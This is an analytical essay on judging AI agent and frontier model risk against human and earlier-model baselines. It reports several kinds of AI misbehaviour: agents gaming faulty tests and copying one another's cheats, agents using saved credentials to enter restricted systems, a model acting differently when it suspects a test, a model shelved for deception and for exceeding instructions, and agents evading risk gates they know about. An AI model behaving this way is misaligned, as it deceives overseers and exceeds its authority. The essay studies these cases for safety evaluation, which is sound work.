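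Driving data include some examples of common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many copies of a system fail together, as when three Waymo cars drove into the same closure. Copies of an office agent may work for thousands of companies. Suppose one group of agents makes 10 harmful changes every month. Another group makes none in 99 months out of 100, but in the remaining month a faulty update causes 1,000 at once. Both average 10 a month, so the usual sum gives them the same risk. Staff can repair 10 harmful changes in a month, but 1,000 at once might put a company out of business.

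A risk balance needs to assign higher severity to harms that occur together. It also needs evidence beyond a clean record, because the second group has a 79% chance of going two years without any harm.

Buying agents from several suppliers may help less than hoped, because models from different companies can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues recreated a case in which an OpenAI agent had entered restricted parts of Australian government health portals. They tested five models from four companies, and the models used a saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

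### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and were told not to write code just to satisfy the test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, stop and report the fault, or cheat by making the test pass.

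In some experiments, the agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions. The record normally labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a sentence explaining how acceptance worked | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
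| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it used the same model as the agents it was checking, so a reviewer does not always miss the faults of agents that share its model. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop this.

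Timing also mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of the agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record). This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

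Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

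The results also depend on the model. One OpenAI model accounted for about 80% of the agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often cheating starts by itself in a real company.

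Risk balances are difficult to judge here because an agent tested alone can behave quite differently in a team. In the invented software company, agents made 1 harmful change per 1,000, compared with the developers' 2. If sharing a record tripled the agents' rate to 3, they would do more harm than the developers. But Vaid tested no people, and people also copy their colleagues' shortcuts. The fair comparison would be between a team of agents and a team of people, and nobody seems to have made it.

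The experiments also show that success scores can mislead. An ordinary benchmark would have scored every cheat as a pass and every honest report of the faulty test as a failure.

### Bounded roles

One response to these problems is to restore something like an operational design domain by dividing the agent's work into narrow roles and finding a human baseline for each. An agent that only matches invoices to orders can process the same invoices as the clerks, and the company can count the wrong payments that result from the agent's work and from theirs.

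Good staff seldom make harmful mistakes, so comparing them with agents takes a large sample. If agents make 1 harmful mistake per 1,000 changes and people make 2, showing the difference takes about 18,600 changes from each, accepting the same chances of a wrong conclusion as RAND did for cars. The invented company's agents would make that many in under two months, but its developers would need more than a year and a half. If the company kept good records, it can use past changes to make up the shortfall. Otherwise, the supplier will probably have replaced the agent before the human baseline is ready.

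Narrow roles can also interact. Huo and colleagues give the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an agent without changing its other procedures. The agent might match the loan officers at approving loans and still cause trouble if the next department relied on those officers to notice forged documents. The bank would have to check the whole process as well as each role.

### Autonomy levels and certificates

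Another response is to limit what an agent may do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. For an agent that pays invoices, they might look like this.

| Level | User's role | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk does the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the invoices, and the clerk can take over |
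| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and regularly asks the clerk for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks the clerk only to approve certain payments |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything while the clerk watches |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and the range of tools it can use. Replit's main repair was to remove a tool, the agent's power to change live data. This protects the data even when nobody is watching, whereas a rule that the agent must ask first works only if somebody reads the request.

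People will stop reading approval requests if there are too many. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 monthly changes in the example, approval would take about 830 hours a month, the work of about five full-time employees. If only the 1% of changes that are hard to reverse needed approval, it would take about eight hours.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to tell other developers and agents how a given agent behaves. A certificate could help a company decide whether to let a supplier's agent into its accounts. It would have to cover the agent's tools as well as its level of autonomy, because an agent that can only do arithmetic poses little risk even when its user only observes. It wouldn't give a rate of harm, so it couldn't establish a positive risk balance.

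In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 8% of those about simple assistants involved actual harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This difference may come mostly from how people found the problems, rather than from lower autonomy being safer. Of the assistant records, 92% describe weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, usually before anybody suffered a loss, compared with 44% of the records about fully autonomous agents.

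Limits on permissions are still the best place to start, because a company can set them before it has any data on human performance. In the accounting example, the agent went from worse than the human worker to better once it had a payment limit, even though it was no more accurate.

### Dropping the human comparison

A company could also judge the agent's actions directly, without comparing them to human performance. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes giving each action a risk score from 0 to 100. An AI model rates the action on several dimensions, such as privacy and fairness, and the score is a weighted average of the ratings. In the paper's sample thresholds, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically, one from 30 to 60 needs some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a person.

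This is quick and works for tasks that nobody has done before, but an average can hide a severe risk on one dimension. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database. On a scale from 0 to 1, the action scores 1 for irreversible loss and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions. With equal weights, the total is 28 out of 100, so a company that used only the thresholds would let the deletion go ahead. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread, and that measure would flag this case for review. Koopman's objection to a single weighted number for cars applies here too.

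Without a human baseline, a company also can't tell whether its limits are too strict. If it allowed at most 0.5 harmful changes per 1,000, it would reject the hypothetical agents, which cause 1, and keep developers who cause 2. For routine work with good records, such as matching invoices, comparing agents with people is worth the effort.

A human baseline is much less useful where people do no comparable work, or where a single failure would be catastrophic. If an agent could empty a company's bank account with one payment, the clerks' error rate would not help the company decide whether to give the agent that power. No clerk has it, and the agent doesn't need it to pay invoices.

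## Release decisions for general-purpose models

A clerk's error rate is no help in deciding whether to release a general-purpose model to millions of people. Nobody knows in advance what they will use it for, and some of the worst uses, such as planning a biological attack, are not work that the model would take over from an employee. Human baselines are hard to find even for office agents, and for general-purpose models developers and regulators mostly use other standards. They compare a new model with the tools people already have, earlier models or rivals' models, or they hold it to a fixed limit, and a model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

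### The risk a model adds

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond that of the tools already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. For example, a model that only repeats information about a pathogen from Wikipedia adds little risk.

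The analyst first names the threat and the people who might carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds to that risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

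Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake sexual images of specific people and low for automated searches for software flaws. People had long used Photoshop to fake sexual images, but open image models let non-experts make them of a specific person, sometimes on a phone, and developers cannot take the models back. For software flaws, attackers already had automated search tools, and defenders could use the models too.

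The second verdict depended on the models of the time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. This doesn't contradict the 2024 verdict, because Astra is not an open model. But the verdict assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that assumption now needs checking.

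Researchers can measure part of the marginal risk with an uplift study. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as writing a plan to obtain a dangerous pathogen. One group uses only the internet, and the other also uses the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies, from RAND and OpenAI, in which models gave no significant advantage over the internet. In 2025 Anthropic reported a larger effect. Plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 25% on average when people had only the internet and 63% when they also had Claude Opus 4.

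The second group scored about 2.5 times as high, but that ratio doesn't show how much danger the model adds. Multiplying a real group of attackers' chance of success by 2.5 would add 1.5 in a million if the chance started at one in a million, and 1.5 in 100 if it started at 1 in 100. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore want companies to state increases in absolute terms, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A good written plan also falls far short of a successful attack, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lack of information may not be the main obstacle.

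Small studies can miss a real effect. If 10% of people succeed at a task using the internet and 20% succeed using the model, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 25 in each group, they would expect two or three successes in the internet group and five in the model group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Suppose 10% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 30% with last year's model and 36% with the new one. The new model adds 26 percentage points compared with the internet alone but only 6 compared with last year's model. The 6-point figure is the right one for deciding whether to replace the old model, but it leaves out the 20 points that the old model had already added.

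### Three developers' frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks. All three have relied on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model calls for stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues explain that a model's abilities are easier to test than the harm it will cause. The thresholds are absolute, since whether a model can design a cyberattack doesn't depend on what people or other models can do, but the safeguards they call for are less fixed.

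| Developer | What calls for stronger safeguards | How rivals can affect them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a High or Critical capability level | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | A model reaches a listed capability | Anthropic recommends the strictest safeguards to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone |
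| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Google DeepMind may make some safeguards depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with Critical capability, it must also meet this standard during development. The phrase leaves OpenAI to decide how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, similarly complains that without a stated level of assurance the framework isn't much of a commitment. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

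Fortune (2025) reported that the clause about rivals drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment under the clause. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

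Anthropic included a similar clause in its 2024 policy, reasoning that it would add little risk if a rival had already created the danger. Its February 2026 version separates the measures the company will take regardless of what others do from a stricter list of measures for the whole industry. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them.

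If a rival has already put a dangerous tool on the internet, one company's restraint may protect hardly anybody. But this reasoning can underestimate the risk when several companies use it at once. Suppose a criminal gang has a 2% chance of shutting down a power grid. Either of two similar models would raise that to 6%, and the two together would raise it to 6.5%. Each company assumes the other's model will be available and calculates that its own release adds half a percentage point. Their estimates add up to 1 percentage point, but the two models together raise the chance by 4.5 points.

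Koessler and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which companies count the models they expect rivals to release, and each acts recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI guards against this by requiring that a rival has actually released the system. The third condition protects less, because once the rival's model is available, almost any similar model adds little to the overall risk.

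### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, compares new models with earlier ones more carefully. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories do not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

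The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know the model in detail, which usually rules out a rival's model. A new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, and no other known difference is likely to increase the risk.

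A leading company's most capable new model will rarely qualify, because it will score higher on at least one relevant measure. The provision mainly helps with smaller models and minor updates, where a full outside evaluation would often repeat work already done. It is weakest for reference models that predate the code, because a company may treat one as safe unless it has reasonable grounds to think otherwise, even if nobody has put it through the full assessment.

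In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law. OpenAI acknowledges there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same model could count as a catastrophic risk under one document and not the other.

### Two decisions in 2026

Anthropic based its decision to release Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 partly on comparisons with its earlier models. Help Net Security reported that the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. In tests inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems), Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

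The "low" rating is an absolute judgement based partly on comparisons with other models. A rate of 3.1% means little alone, because the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox and real work seldom offers the same opportunities to misbehave. Comparing models is more informative, but the result depends on the baseline. Mythos 5.2 is 92% better than Mythos 5 but about the same as Opus 5.5. Its outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real behaviour harder to predict. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the comparison makes it look better than it is.

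OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, ahead of a planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back for directions.

OpenAI's bar was absolute, in that a model could fall short of it however it compared with earlier models or people. The company also uses relative evidence. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That is an improvement, but it doesn't establish whether either model was safe enough.

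Shelving a model is expensive, so the decision is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's standard has some force. But OpenAI set the standard itself and can change it. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting limits before estimating a model's risk, because a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find the risk acceptable.

A release decision also comes too late for some dangers. Axios reports that another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes pausing some training for two weeks and holding back the company's largest planned training run. The company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers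 should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a company accepts a new model if its risk is no more than 5% above that of the last one. If every model uses the whole allowance, the risk after n releases is

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

where R₀ is the risk of the first model. After ten releases, 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63, so the risk has risen by 63%. After fifteen it has more than doubled, although no single decision looked reckless. If people also used the tenth new model twice as much as the first, total harm would be more than three times as high.

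Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a general version of this problem for a rule that ignores small increases in the likelihood of a catastrophe but rejects large ones, whatever the benefits. If the company applied this rule to the ten releases, it could prefer each new model to the one before, because the new model is more useful and only slightly more dangerous. But if it compared the last model directly with the first, it would prefer the first. These preferences are circular, so the company's choice depends on which models it compares.

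Comparing every model with a fixed reference point limits how far small increases in risk can add up. If no model may exceed the first one's risk by more than 10%, a first increase of 5% passes, but a second brings the total to 10.25% and fails. The railway principle GAMAB would be stricter, since it allows no overall increase in risk over the existing system. However, a company that compares each model only with its predecessor may be unable to tell a small increase from none.

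Comparing each new model with a fixed reference, rather than with its predecessor, makes an accumulated increase in misbehavior much easier to detect. Suppose one model misbehaves in 3.1% of test scenarios and the next in 3.26%, a relative increase of 5%. Testers would need about 160,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. After ten such increases, the rate would be about 5.0%, and testers would need only about 1,300 scenarios per model to have the same chance of detecting the difference from the original.

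This works only if the tests stay comparable. A newer model may recognise an old test, or have abilities that the test never covered. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests alongside other methods, including monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A company could keep the original limit while adding new tests, but it would have to run the reference model on those tests too.

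### Judging a change to an agent

A company can also use the earlier model only as a source of evidence, rather than as the standard a new model must meet. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, propose this for changes to agents already in use. The company declares a maximum for harm and a minimum for successful work, then uses its records to work out whether the changed agent would meet both. Without the minimum, an agent that refused every task would pass because it would do no harm.

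The main example is an agent whose every action gets a risk score from a second model, the monitor. A gate then allows or blocks the action. A company that wants a stricter gate can replay its logs to find where the new gate would have acted differently. If nothing in a session differs, the old result still applies. If the new gate would have ended the session, the company counts a failed task and any harm already done. Sessions are harder to assess when the new gate would have blocked an action and let the agent try something else, because the company can't tell from the log what the agent would have done next.

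Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 sessions and a harm ceiling of 3%. In 900 of them, the new gate would have changed nothing, and 9 of those sessions caused harm. In the other 100, it would have refused something and let the agent retry. Depending on how the retries went, the harm rate with the new gate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%, so the company can't tell from the logs alone whether it would stay under the ceiling. The company then restores the agent's environment to the moment before each refusal and reruns only those 100 sessions. If 11 cause harm, the total is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Allowing for chance, the upper limit is about 2.9%, just under the ceiling.

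Zhao and colleagues tested this with two retry gates and a log of 7,200 sessions. The log alone was not enough to decide either case. Rerunning the blocked sessions led to the same decisions as live tests with half the agent calls. They also found that logs must record when harm happened. Without that timing, nobody can tell whether a new gate would have stopped the agent in time, and in one test the harm ceiling that the company could certify rose as much as 2.5-fold.

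Because the ceiling doesn't move, small increases can't accumulate indefinitely. An agent that starts at 2% and gets 5% worse with each change would reach 2.95% after eight changes and fail at the ninth. The company could still let an agent become nearly 50% more harmful while passing every time. The method also assumes that the agent has no information about the new gate. Zhao and colleagues found that announcing a gate to the agent made their predictions wrong.

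### Catastrophe and expected savings

Adding up expected harm works for crashes and wrong prescriptions, which happen often enough to count, but it becomes unreliable when most of the expected harm comes from one event that has never happened.

Suppose a model would save 20,000 lives a year through better medicine but add a small yearly chance of a disaster that kills a billion people.

| Added yearly chance of disaster | Expected deaths a year | Expected lives saved on balance |
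|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | −80,000 |

The balance turns negative when a model has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing a billion people, and nobody can estimate such a chance precisely enough to know whether a model is above or below that threshold. There is also no human baseline, because doctors and programmers have no measurable rate of causing a disaster on that scale. Experience helps very little, since fifty years without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance was below about 6%.

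Staged deployment is also less useful for general-purpose models. A regulator can start with a few robotaxis and suspend them after a crash, but a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it. If the harm is irreversible, there may be no chance to make up for it later.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, should guide capability thresholds. A risk model links the two by estimating how a capability leads to harm. Suppose the limit for an AI model is an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. If 20 groups try each year and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, the AI model may raise each group's chance by at most 50%. The company would then set its capability threshold where uplift studies and other evidence suggest an increase of that size. If 200 groups are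 trying, the AI model may raise each group's chance by at most 5%.

Companies don't know how many such groups there are. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence on attackers, while companies know the models. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk. Other industries don't agree on a limit to copy, since the yearly chance they accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, not to settle them automatically. Crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto.

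Stefánsson also proves that if an absolute limit applies to total risk, a regulator can't safely judge one case at a time. Thirty models might each add a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster, which looks acceptable alone, but together they add about 30 in a million. The American rules for rocket launches offer a partial answer. Regulators once allowed 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator could likewise set a total and divide it among models, though it would have to leave room for models not yet built.

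### The cost of refusing

Refusing to release a model also leads to deaths if the model would have saved lives. In the first row of the table, a permanent ban would lose 19,000 expected lives a year. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits the benefits of releasing a model and the downsides of withholding it, so it cannot settle a release decision by itself. Stefánsson notes that most people support AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because of benefits such as fewer road deaths and better diagnoses. He thinks the claim that no benefit could justify any added risk of catastrophe is too implausible to take seriously.

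A model may also protect against the disasters that a limit is meant to prevent. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a new model added a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster but its use in defence removed a 2-in-100,000 chance, withholding it would make a disaster more likely. A limit should therefore apply to the net change in catastrophic risk. But a company shouldn't get credit for defences that nobody has built, and it can often give defenders the model before releasing it more widely.

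Rules that forbid companies from weighing costs may only lead them to hide that they do it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, criticised a draft requirement to reduce the risks of certain AI systems "as far as possible". European regulators had interpreted the same words strictly for medical devices, and some consultants responded by advising manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's wording, which required reasonable judgements that others could examine.

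For catastrophic risks, the choice is usually between releasing a model now and releasing a safer one later. In the second row of the table, the model saves a net 10,000 expected lives a year. Delaying its release by two months would lose about 1,700 of them. If the developer used the time to halve the chance of disaster, the safer model would save another 5,000 a year and make up the loss within four months of its release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the planned date.
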